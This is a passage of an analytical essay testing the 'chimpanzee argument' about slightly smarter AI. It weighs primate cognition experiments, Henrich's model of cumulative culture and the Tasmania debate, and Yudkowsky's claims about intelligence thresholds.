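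The experiment compares the pattern of abilities in the two species, but it can't measure the distance between them. If a piano teacher pairs a child with an adult beginner who reads music equally well, and the child keeps time far better, the teacher learns how their skills differ but not how good either will be in ten years. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is also much nearer the end of its development than a child of two and a half.

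One advantage of testing toddlers is that they haven't started school. But their brains keep maturing for many years, and they learn more language, counting and practical knowledge as they grow. An adult's lead over a chimpanzee comes from both maturing and learning, and a test on toddlers leaves out much of both. Herrmann and colleagues think learning from other people accounts for most of the lead, but their scores can't separate the effects of learning from those of maturing.

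Later work casts doubt on how finely the tests measure cognition. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that 18 macaques and baboons performed at a level largely comparable to that of the apes. These monkeys have 1 to 3 billion neurons in the cortex, while chimpanzees have 8 billion. Another team reported a similar result for ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

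Monkeys, ravens and apes may be about equally good at finding hidden food, or the tests may be too coarse to detect differences between them. If the tests are too coarse, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are weak evidence that the two understand objects equally well.

### Memory for numbers

In a well-known test that the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to beat adult humans. *A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes how numerals between 1 and 9 appeared on a touchscreen for a limited time before white squares covered them. The participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. With five numerals, Ayumu got about 80 per cent of trials right, even when the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second. University students got about 40 per cent right at that speed.

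But unlike the students, Ayumu had practised for a long time. The psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that two people who practised the task reached his level. Their study was tiny, but two people are enough to refute the claim that no human could match him. Ayumu's result still shows that a chimpanzee can match trained adults at remembering a briefly glimpsed arrangement, which is a higher standard than matching toddlers.

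The task tests more than memory, so a low score isn't always a failure of memory. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, researchers extended the task to two-digit numerals and found that scores fell as the lists got longer, even when the numerals stayed visible. The chimpanzees evidently found some of the sequences hard to put in order.

An excellent memory of this kind probably contributes little to research, because a scientist can write numbers down and look at them again. Ayumu's performance is a reason not to assume that people are better at every mental skill, but it is weak evidence about the skills that produce discoveries.

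### Changing one's mind

Weighing evidence is much closer to what scientists do. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees change their minds when they should. An experimenter hid food in one of two places. A chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one place and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other and could choose again.

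In the first experiment, Nautilus reports, the strong clue was seeing the food in a container and the weak clue was hearing it rattle. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch equally often whichever clue came first. A rational one would switch when a strong clue followed a weak one, and keep its first choice when the order was reversed. The chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the irrational one. Schleihauf and colleagues add that the animals didn't give any type of clue a fixed value, but judged it against the other clue available.

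*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, describes two experiments, each with 15 chimpanzees, that varied the order of strong and weak clues. In both, the chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often if the weak clue came first. In a third experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, the researchers undermined the original clue without offering one for the other place. A chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple through blurry glass and chose that side. The experimenter then revealed a picture of an apple stuck to a screen. In a version with sound, the chimpanzee heard a rattle and then discovered a stone that could have caused it.

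The chimpanzees switched more often after these revelations than after harmless ones, such as a clear screen or a leaf. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This switching is harder to explain as a simple preference for the stronger clue, because the picture and the stone only removed a reason to trust the first choice and gave the animal no direct reason to favour the other place.

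A fourth experiment tested whether chimpanzees take account of what others know. A competitor chose the opposite place from the chimpanzee, which could see whether the competitor had looked at any evidence but not what that evidence was. The chimpanzee changed its mind more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzee did. This result is less secure than the others, because chance alone would produce a similar result about once in 23 times.

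These experiments make it difficult to argue that only humans can do science because only they respond rationally to evidence. Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that chimpanzees reflect on how good their evidence is. But the researchers compared the chimpanzees with a formal model of rational choice, not with adult humans, so we can't tell from the results how far behind chimpanzees are. The chimpanzees also judged only a few clues about food in front of them, while a scientist may have to weigh thousands of observations, many made by people she has never met, about something nobody has ever seen.

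### Where the gap is small and where it is large

On present evidence, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is small for remembering where something is, comparing amounts, using a simple tool and using a clue to choose between two places. For several of these skills, though, the humans tested were toddlers. At two and a half, children are already far ahead of chimpanzees at copying a solution, and ahead by less at working out what others intend. Among adults, the gap is larger still for language, mathematics and long chains of reasoning. Research depends on all three, and chimpanzees do so little of them that the two species can hardly be compared by score.

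Averaging these results would be misleading because the gap varies widely between tasks. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, the chimpanzees did better on some tasks, while the children succeeded more than eight times as often at copying a solution. If the physical and social tasks count equally, the children scored 71 per cent and the chimpanzees 52, which looks like a modest lead. The children could have had the same lead by being slightly better at everything.

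The first premise is therefore true only in the sense that chimpanzees and humans have similar genes, brains built to the same general plan and several basic skills in common. The two species are far apart in the abilities that research requires, although a small change in brain design may have caused that large difference. The tests on toddlers suggest that humans have an early and very large advantage in learning from others, rather than a little more of every ability. Learning from others lets people use knowledge that they could never have worked out alone.

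## Individual ability or accumulated culture

According to the second premise of the chimpanzee argument, the cognitive difference between chimpanzees and humans explains why only humans have science and technology. The rival explanation is cumulative culture. Evidence for judging between them can come from people who had the same kind of brain but different knowledge, and from chimpanzees who had access to human knowledge.

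### A long wait for science

The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old. People began farming roughly 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, and modern experimental science is about 400 years old. If the history of the species were compressed into one day, farming would start about an hour before midnight, writing at 11:36 p.m. and modern science in the last two minutes.

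The writer David Chapman objects in his book *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he says the cause was apparently cultural evolution, not a rise in innate intelligence. He is almost certain that the same is true of the industrial revolution. A commenter quotes this passage in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

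*Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, a 2021 study of rock art, reports no evidence that differences in brain size, brain shape or innate ability explain when and where human cultures changed over the past 50,000 years. The idea that a mutation around 50,000 years ago suddenly produced the modern mind lost support as many supposedly modern kinds of behaviour turned out to be older.

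People in the Middle East, China and Mexico took up farming independently, long after their ancestors had separated. Their brains' wiring could have changed without leaving evidence in their skulls, which preserve a brain's size and shape but not its wiring. However, that change would have had to happen separately in each population. It is simpler to suppose they all already had the ability, and that conditions such as the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age made farming worthwhile.

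Yudkowsky mentions one possible exception, which he treats as a small caveat. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that more conscientious British merchants and shopkeepers seemed to have more children, and suggested that natural selection helped prepare the way for the industrial revolution. Yudkowsky thinks the main difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries is time, because many discoveries have to come in order. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity.

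Chapman's dates are sound, but he understates what people could do before farming. They cooked, made clothes and crossed the sea to Australia, while chimpanzees stayed in the forests and woodlands of Africa. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that people already relied on grinding, cooking and other ways of preparing food that they had to learn from others.

The long wait is also compatible with a large role for the brain. Suppose that a population's knowledge doubles every 20,000 years because its members are just good enough at learning to add to it. After 200,000 years it has doubled ten times and is about a thousand times its original size. Half of the increase comes in the last 20,000 years, although nobody's brain has changed. Chimpanzees have had at least as much time as humans but have accumulated very little knowledge. The timeline therefore shows that a human brain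 isn't enough to produce science, but not that a chimpanzee's brain would have done as well.

### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbours

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance mainly to what they learn from one another, and much less to individual cleverness. Some of his best-known evidence is about European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where other people lived comfortably.

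In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills became stranded at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves and ate plenty of it, but they kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Henrich argues that the explorers skipped steps in the traditional preparation that made it safer. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

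Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition ended even worse. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families hunted seals, built snow houses and raised children.

These explorers had human brains and, in many cases, a good education, so general ability can't replace local knowledge within a few months. But they were also hungry, often ill and short of time, and Henrich chose cases in which explorers failed. They also had a great deal of cultural knowledge, but it was about other places.

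Survival skills also differ from science in that a cook can follow a nardoo recipe perfectly without knowing why any step is necessary, while a scientist usually has to know why a method works to improve it. Science still depends heavily on inherited knowledge. A commenter in the online discussion remarks that most people can learn mathematics, but few would have invented Arabic numerals by themselves.

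### What happened in Tasmania

A whole society can lose knowledge it once had. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea covered the land route and cut them off.

When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. The Tasmanians had apparently made some better equipment in the past. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. The Tasmanians had probably used some of them to sew warm clothes,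 but those whom Europeans met wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease on their bare skin.

Fish bones also disappeared about 3,800 years ago. Henrich infers that people stopped fishing, although one archaeologist has suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had killed. Henrich replies that this would only mean the Tasmanians had never developed fishing, rather than that they had lost it.

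Some archaeologists have argued that these changes were sensible responses to a cool, wet climate. Henrich tests this against Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is further south than Tasmania and has similar weather. Its people sewed capes and leggings, fished with nets and spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich therefore blames the losses on isolation, which left the Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from.

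### Henrich's model

Henrich turned this idea into a mathematical model. In it, *N* people all try to learn net-making from the best net-maker in the group. Most end up worse than her, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The next learners all copy the new best net-maker, and the process repeats.

Two numbers describe the copying. The most common result falls short of the best net-maker's skill by an amount α, so α is large for skills that are hard to pick up. The learners' results also vary, and β measures how widely. The average skill of the group then changes in each round by

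Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount every time *N* doubles.

Henrich's formula assumes that skill has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. In a group of *N* people, the most skilled person is on average β × ln *N* above the group's mean. People who copy that person typically end up α below them, but the long tail of lucky results raises the average by 0.577β, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. Subtracting this loss from the most skilled person's lead gives the formula.

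Henrich estimates that about 1,000 Tasmanians were learning any given skill. He starts from a population of 4,000, halves it because men and women did different work, and leaves out the children. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.908, so the bracket comes to 7.485. Skill therefore grows if α is less than 7.485 times β and decays if α is greater. The table gives the change per round for two skills and three group sizes. The group of 50 represents a chimpanzee community of typical size.

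| Learners | Harder skill (α/β = 8) | Easier skill (α/β = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3.51β | −2.51β |
| 1,000 | −0.52β | +0.48β |
| 4,000 | +0.87β | +1.87β |

The column for the harder skill shows what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. The skill slowly improves while 4,000 people learn from one another, but decays after the population falls to 1,000. The easier skill keeps improving after the fall, but more slowly. This fits the archaeological record, in which stone tools became smaller and finer while bone tools were disappearing.

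The row for 1,000 learners matters most for the chimpanzee argument. Cutting α/β by one eighth, from 8 to 7, turns decay into growth. A population that learned slightly better than another of the same size could improve its skills for thousands of years while the other's declined. A small cognitive difference could then have had enormous effects, as the argument's defenders believe.

This works only near the tipping point, which is about 1,670 learners for the harder skill and 620 for the easier one. A group of 50 loses both skills even with the better learners. In the model, more learners can make up for lower ability and vice versa, and lowering α/β by 1 helps as much as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. But relying on numbers alone soon becomes impractical, since a population would need about 270 million learners to keep a skill with α/β = 20.

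The model also doesn't represent the kind of ability that the chimpanzee argument is about. A slightly smarter AI is by definition better at choosing and solving problems, but a low α only means that people copy well. Individual ingenuity matters in the model because people who try different things raise β, but a brilliant net-maker has no lasting effect if nobody can copy her. Henrich also assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. He calls cumulative culture the joint product of those abilities and social conditions, so his model can't be used to work out how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from each.

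### The dispute over population size

The most thorough criticism of the model is *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, by Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016). They object that the result depends on everyone copying the best person, whereas children in small societies mostly learn from their parents. In their simulations, skill doesn't depend on population size if people copy only their parents, or only whatever is most common.

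They also think Henrich is wrong about Tasmania. Bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and performed elaborate songs, dances and funeral rites, all of which would have been harder to learn. Vaesen and colleagues even disagree with Henrich about the boats. They credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, while he describes crude rafts that swimming women pulled through cold water.

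People can also respond to a loss of skill without giving up the tool. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets until disease kills some of its members and the catch falls to 90. The survivors could practise more, eat more of something else or simply accept the smaller catch, since they have fewer people to feed.

Vaesen and colleagues reviewed eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one in 10 groups from Oceania and the other in 45 food-producing societies on several continents. Four of the other six linked complexity only to environmental risk, such as the danger of a failed food supply. Even the two studies that found a link with population didn't account for specialisation. A larger society can support full-time blacksmiths,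 for example, who get better because they practise more.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best person in only a fraction *p* of cases and their parents in the rest, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*. With *p* = 0.1, the easier skill in a group of 1,000 still improves, but by 0.048β per round instead of 0.48β. Population size stops mattering only if *p* is zero. They cite evidence that people in small societies usually learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is conspicuously better. The Aka of central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

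The mathematical part of this reply succeeds, at least against the objection about parents. Henrich and colleagues also reply that the eight studies counted the wrong people, because what matters is how many people share information, including members of neighbouring groups. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test, since nobody has records of who learned from whom. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) shows that the relevant number depends on how people copy as well as on how groups are connected, and that it can fall well below the census population when many people copy one person. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) suggests that contact between groups may explain why the studies disagree.

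Experiments haven't settled the matter either. Henrich and colleagues point to laboratory studies in which larger groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), groups of different sizes made paper planes over several experimental generations, and the smaller groups' planes improved most. Henrich's model allows small groups to get better at easy skills like folding paper planes, but not to get better faster than large groups.

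Neither side of the dispute about population size denies that human societies with equally capable people can end up with very different technology, and this matters more for the chimpanzee argument than which side is right. Vaesen and colleagues propose environmental risk, specialisation and pressure on food supplies as alternative causes, none of which is a difference in brains.

### Giving chimpanzees something to learn

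None of this evidence compares humans with chimpanzees, who also have traditions. According to *The archaeology of climate change* (2025), cumulative culture isn't unique to humans, though it is a key adaptation of our lineage. Henrich cites a study of orangutans and chimpanzees in which groups had more traditions if their members had more chances to mix with others besides close relatives. Food scarcity and free time made no difference. Apes too may therefore have more traditions when they have more companions to learn from.

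In 2012 the biologist Lewis Dean and his colleagues tested whether chimpanzees build on one another's solutions. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage depended on the one before and brought a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four others had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The children had two and a half hours, and in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

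The children taught each other, copied each other's actions and shared the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did very little of this and mostly worked for themselves. Herrmann and colleagues also found that toddlers were far better than chimpanzees at copying a solution. The box may have suited the children better because people designed it, but the chimpanzees had twelve times as long to work on it.

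A 2024 study makes chimpanzees look better at learning. Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues worked with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts out of a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned how to do it over the next three months.

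Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill that none of them managed to invent, and cumulative culture depends on this kind of learning. But humans invented the skill, and the experiment didn't test whether the learners would add a step of their own. Most of the chimpanzees who could have learned the skill didn't. If each generation passed it on to only a minority, it could easily die out.

A stronger test is to surround a chimpanzee with human culture. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home and tried to teach her to speak. She learned to say about four words. A chimpanzee's throat and mouth are badly suited to speech, so later researchers taught apes hand signs or symbols instead. Some learned a hundred or more, but none learned to converse like a young child, let alone study mathematics.

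Apes raised in human homes are important evidence against the view that culture explains the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees. If individual intelligence were equal, these apes should have learned much more of what children learn there. One commenter in the online discussion claims that a single human and a single chimpanzee are virtually equal in intelligence, and that a child who grows up without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. Such children are poor evidence, since most of them suffered terrible neglect.

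### Dividing the credit

It would be convenient to give brains, say, 30 per cent of the credit for the Moon landing and culture the other 70. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky compares dividing credit this way to explaining the return on an investment portfolio that has earned 20 per cent. The better its shares did, the worse its bonds must have done. Likewise, larger populations, writing, larger brains and better mental algorithms could each help explain why humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, but the more any one of them explains, the less is left for the others.

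He then imagines a reader replying that this is silly because the causes depend on each other. If engineers connected chimpanzees' brains so that one animal could pass a skill directly to another, the chimpanzees would have an excellent way to accumulate knowledge, but they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. People needed both writing and general intelligence to invent science.

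Credit for the human advantage over chimpanzees can't be divided between ability and inherited knowledge the way a portfolio's return can be divided between shares and bonds. The returns on shares and bonds add up, but ability and knowledge are complements, so each adds more when there is more of the other. In an invented example, research output equals ability multiplied by knowledge. A chimpanzee has 1 of each, and a human has an ability of 10 and knowledge of 10,000. Giving the chimpanzee human ability would raise its output from 1 to 10, a gain of 9. Giving the human a chimpanzee's ability would lower output from 100,000 to 10,000, a loss of 90,000. The same difference in ability changes output by 9 or by 90,000, depending on how much knowledge goes with it.

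Yudkowsky replies to the imagined reader that even if individual ability and accumulated culture are both necessary, a single brain obviously doesn't discover and use electricity alone. Speech and writing let thinking add up across populations and centuries. He then combines the objections into one argument against his own position. Most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans may come from large numbers of people who share knowledge and can grasp abstractions such as algebra, leaving little for brain size or better algorithms as such to explain. He answers mainly that there may be more thresholds ahead, which leaves open how much each factor contributed to the gap.

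The printing press changed how knowledge accumulated while brains stayed the same. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe how printing made it easier to share accurate tables of the positions of stars and planets, which helped sailors navigate over long distances. Yudkowsky mentions the press because its benefits seem to have been greater than those of speech or writing, which would be surprising if culture's contribution had come all at once.

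Pothos and Widdows go further than Yudkowsky's imagined critic. They attribute human achievement to "communities of knowledge", meaning that everyone relies on what other people know. They list invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness as the other ingredients. Because they find all four in many animals, they conclude that, apart from complex language, human intelligence doesn't differ in kind from the intelligence of those animals.

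Making an exception for language concedes most of the argument, because language belongs to individual ability as much as to culture. It makes communities of knowledge possible, but a child's brain acquires it within a few years, while apes with human teachers don't. It is also doubtful that the animals equal humans at inference, since the chimpanzees in the experiments on changing one's mind had only a few clues to weigh.

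The second premise is therefore half right. The cognitive difference explains why humans could start to accumulate knowledge while chimpanzees could barely do so, if at all. It doesn't by itself explain why people have spacecraft now and had none 50,000 years ago. Using the Moon landing to compare the two species greatly exaggerates what the difference in brains would achieve alone, because humans had thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to draw on and chimpanzees have almost none.

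### An heir among other heirs

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, learns from an enormous amount of text, including much of what scientists have published, so it starts with the accumulated human knowledge that chimpanzees lack. One commenter in the online discussion calls this a "culture overhang". The commenter suggests that if someone had taken the necessary computers and software back to 1950, the resulting model might not have been able to do much, because it would have had no internet to learn from.

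But human researchers have the same accumulated knowledge as the AI. In the invented example, an AI with an ability of 11 and the same knowledge of 10,000 would produce 110,000 to the human's 100,000, a lead of 10 per cent. Even an AI with an ability of 100, which is ten times the human's, just as the human's is ten times the chimpanzee's, would produce only ten times as much as the human. The human produces 100,000 times as much as the chimpanzee because the human has more ability and more knowledge, and the two multiply. The AI exceeds the human only in ability. Output may rise faster than ability, which would make the AI's lead larger. The example shows only that one can't infer the size of that lead from the comparison with chimpanzees.

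An AI might make better use of accumulated knowledge, though, because human researchers need years to reach the frontier of even one field. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) points out that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to spend more time and effort learning it. In his models, progress eventually stops because people use up their time and effort learning what is already known. An AI that had learned many fields would avoid part of this problem. For example, it could notice that a chemist had already solved a geologist's problem when neither had read the other's work.

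That advantage is separate from being slightly smarter, because a well-read AI could have it with only ordinary problem-solving ability. People can also get some of it by working in teams or by asking the AI.

The written record also has gaps. Henrich notes that straightening a crooked piece of wood for an arrow involves details that are hard to work out, and that small errors ruin the result. Laboratories have similar tricks, which newcomers pick up by watching a colleague's hands. An AI that learns only from text learns these skills badly compared with a human apprentice.

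Once the AI starts making its own discoveries, human researchers can build on them if it publishes them. But if its owner keeps them secret, or if people need years to understand them, the AI will be working with knowledge that its human rivals don't have. A small lead in ability could then grow into a large lead in knowledge, and the comparison with chimpanzees would become more apt.

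## Whether a comparable step exists above the human level

The third premise is that there could be a step above humans comparable to the one from chimpanzees to humans, and that it would bring comparable gains in research. Nobody has observed such a step, so writers who debate it ask whether the abilities that set humans apart can grow much further, and whether the way those abilities evolved shows how hard the next improvement would be.

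### Steps from zero to one

Vinding argues that the most important human gains can't happen twice. Humans use symbolic language, in which words and signs stand for complex ideas, and build on their ancestors' inventions. He says chimpanzees do neither and describes both differences as steps from zero to one. Astronomers already predict planetary movements very accurately, so a cleverer astronomer could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists could discover natural selection only once. People can still harness more energy or store more information, but he regards this as more of the same, because humanity already makes such gains every year without a new species.

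If Vinding is right, language and cumulative technology are one-time thresholds, and the third premise fails. But planetary motion is an example that favours this view, because little remains to discover about it. Nobody can cure Alzheimer's disease, and physicists don't know what most of the matter in the universe is made of. A step from zero also looks infinitely large as a ratio, however little it brings. A village takes such a step when it gets its first doctor, but a hospital that later adds more doctors may save far more lives.

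Vinding, like Chapman, places these leaps in the cultural development of modern humans rather than at the split from chimpanzees. But if they happened gradually, they may not be over. He says the growth of knowledge has kept accelerating in recent centuries, so it looks more like a gradual process than a single step.

### Whether people can already understand anything

Some writers, including the physicist David Deutsch in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), hold that nothing lies above the human level except more speed and memory. Deutsch points out that a small change can give a system unlimited reach. Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers, but with ten digits and the rule that a digit's place determines its value, people can write any whole number. He thinks human thought made a similar jump when people became able to create explanations, and that people can now understand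 anything that has an explanation. In his view, a machine might think faster or remember more, but people could make up for that with computers of their own.

Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), as Yudkowsky recounts, includes a fictional "General Intelligence Theorem", which holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Egan's future therefore has human-level minds on fast computers but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky traces the idea to the Church-Turing thesis in computer science, which implies that a cheap laptop can carry out any calculation a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory.

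A mind is universal, in one sense, if it can eventually learn any real-world subject that another mind can learn. In *Are Human Brains Universal?*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong applies this idea to practical problems. Chimpanzees will never launch a rocket unless they evolve into something cleverer, but the contributor can't think of anything comparably useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation couldn't do before the end of the universe.

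However, the contributor also expects a superintelligence to hold far more in mind at once, master millions of fields and work on every part of a problem in parallel, so that it might solve in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries. This concession matters more to the chimpanzee argument than universality does, because research output is the amount of new knowledge produced in a given time. If people need 300 years to solve a problem and a machine needs three, both can solve it, but the machine's output is a hundred times as high. Universality is a good reply to Tyson's worry that we couldn't comprehend a superior mind, but it does not answer the claim about research.

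It is also doubtful that individual people are universal. Yudkowsky observes that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and that some probably never could. If universality were all or nothing, its threshold would have to fall somewhere within the range of human ability, and it is hard to say where. The LessWrong contributor avoids this difficulty by attributing universality to human civilisation, which includes the people who can learn linear algebra.

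Yudkowsky's main reply is that someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. He imagines a person who can't learn linear algebra but who is immortal, never bored and supplied with endless paper tape. This person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, step by step. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't, because their own brain would have no concepts suited to the subject. An immortal mouse could also run any computation in principle, but it would still achieve much less than a human in any length of time that matters.

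Deutsch could answer that people, unlike mice, can invent the concepts they lack, as they evidently did with linear algebra. But developing linear algebra took many generations of mathematicians, and a mind that formed such concepts more readily would do the same work sooner. The dispute is then about how quickly a mind finds good concepts, and universality places no limit on that speed.

Yudkowsky concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can imagine. He doesn't consider this strong evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be useless, and the sample is biased because people can't list technologies they are unable to imagine. The LessWrong contributor distrusts this reasoning and thinks people could at least describe a problem that was beyond them. This may be true of a problem that is easy to state, such as predicting the weather a year ahead, but it is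 less plausible for one that only makes sense to someone who already has the right concepts, such as a question about matrices.

### How far past the threshold humans are

Yudkowsky finds it harder to dismiss a threshold of communication than a threshold of general understanding. Humans may have gained most of the benefit once they could pool their thinking through language. He replies that they may be closer to 1 per cent over this threshold than 99 per cent. Teachers can't transfer a skill directly, so every student has to spend years learning it. Thousands of brilliant AIs might copy skills directly from one another.

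He then counters his own argument by suggesting that the first 1 per cent may be worth more than all the rest. He leaves the details open, but in a simple version, a civilisation's achievement is proportional to its largest pool of shared thinking. If 100 million people share nothing, the largest pool is one person's thinking. If each shares 1 per cent, the pool equals the thinking of a million people, and if they share everything, it equals the thinking of all 100 million. The first 1 per cent therefore multiplies achievement by a million, and the other 99 per cent multiplies it by only another hundred.

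A second gain equal to a hundred times today's research output would still leave human research far behind. The example is therefore evidence against the claim that a further step would bring a gain comparable to the first, but not against the claim that AI could outpace people.

The first nuclear reactor shows that one threshold can lie just above another. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had produced that average by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

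Yudkowsky uses the reactor to explain feedback and warns that he doesn't intend it as an argument by analogy. The reactor is a counterexample to the general idea that a system that has crossed one threshold has no more ahead of it. But it gives no reason to expect a second threshold just above human intelligence, which a *slightly* smarter AI would need to cross to outpace human research.

He thinks several more thresholds are already visible. Humans can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. They also can't redesign their minds to create suitable concepts for whatever problem they meet. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones are in the past. He admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

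His scepticism is reasonable, but most of these thresholds have little to do with being slightly smarter. An AI that spreads onto more computers or copies its skills gains speed or numbers, but the definition of "slightly smarter" holds speed and numbers equal. A human researcher can already hand long, exact calculations to an ordinary computer. Creating better concepts is different because it would make a researcher better at choosing and solving problems. But nobody knows how far above the human level that threshold lies, and an AI that falls short of it might gain very little.

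### Chimpanzees and leopards

Other pairs of species can also provide evidence about thresholds. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* begins by noting that the human-chimpanzee comparison is a single case. Chimpanzees are cleverer than the leopards and lions they live among, but don't dominate these animals and are sometimes killed by them. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls it.

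The writer concludes that power doesn't simply rise with intelligence. A divide seems to separate humans from all other animals. There might be another between humans and AI, but the writer sees no grounds for being, say, 90 per cent confident of it. Commenters suggest several causes for the existing divide, including large-scale cooperation, food storage and weapons such as the bow and arrow. One argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could only accumulate it faster. Another replies in effect that nobody can locate the next threshold from a single example.

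The same pattern is even clearer for research. Mice, monkeys and chimpanzees differ greatly in intelligence, but none of them has produced any science. Several large steps in ability brought no research output, and then one step, together with a long accumulation of culture, brought all of it. A defender of the chimpanzee argument can fairly reply that the earlier steps are irrelevant to a species that already does science, but excluding them leaves only one step on which to base a forecast, and that step started from no science at all.

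### Why brains kept growing

Yudkowsky also draws evidence from human evolution. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If further thinking were worth little, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that saves the energy. If further thinking were valuable, selection could favour a larger brain that uses more energy than before, just as a household that buys more efficient bulbs may light so many more rooms that its bill goes up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Our ancestors' brains grew while, in Yudkowsky's view, their algorithms were improving, so he infers that extra thinking was still well worth the energy.

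He gives no formula, but a simple one shows what the inference requires. Let *E* be the energy the brain uses and *a* the amount of thinking it gets from each unit of energy, so that it does *aE* of thinking in total. Let *c* be the cost of a unit of energy and *k* the value of thinking for survival and reproduction. If the benefit of thinking grows only logarithmically, natural selection should favour the brain size that maximises

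*k* ln(*aE*) − *cE*.

If the benefit grows logarithmically, the best brain size is *E* = *k*/*c*. This doesn't depend on efficiency, so better algorithms would make the brain think more without making it larger. If the benefit grows as a square root, the best size is *E* = *k*²*a*/(4*c*²), and a brain that becomes twice as efficient should also become twice as large. If better algorithms alone made the brain grow, the returns must have been better than the logarithmic ones in Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle".

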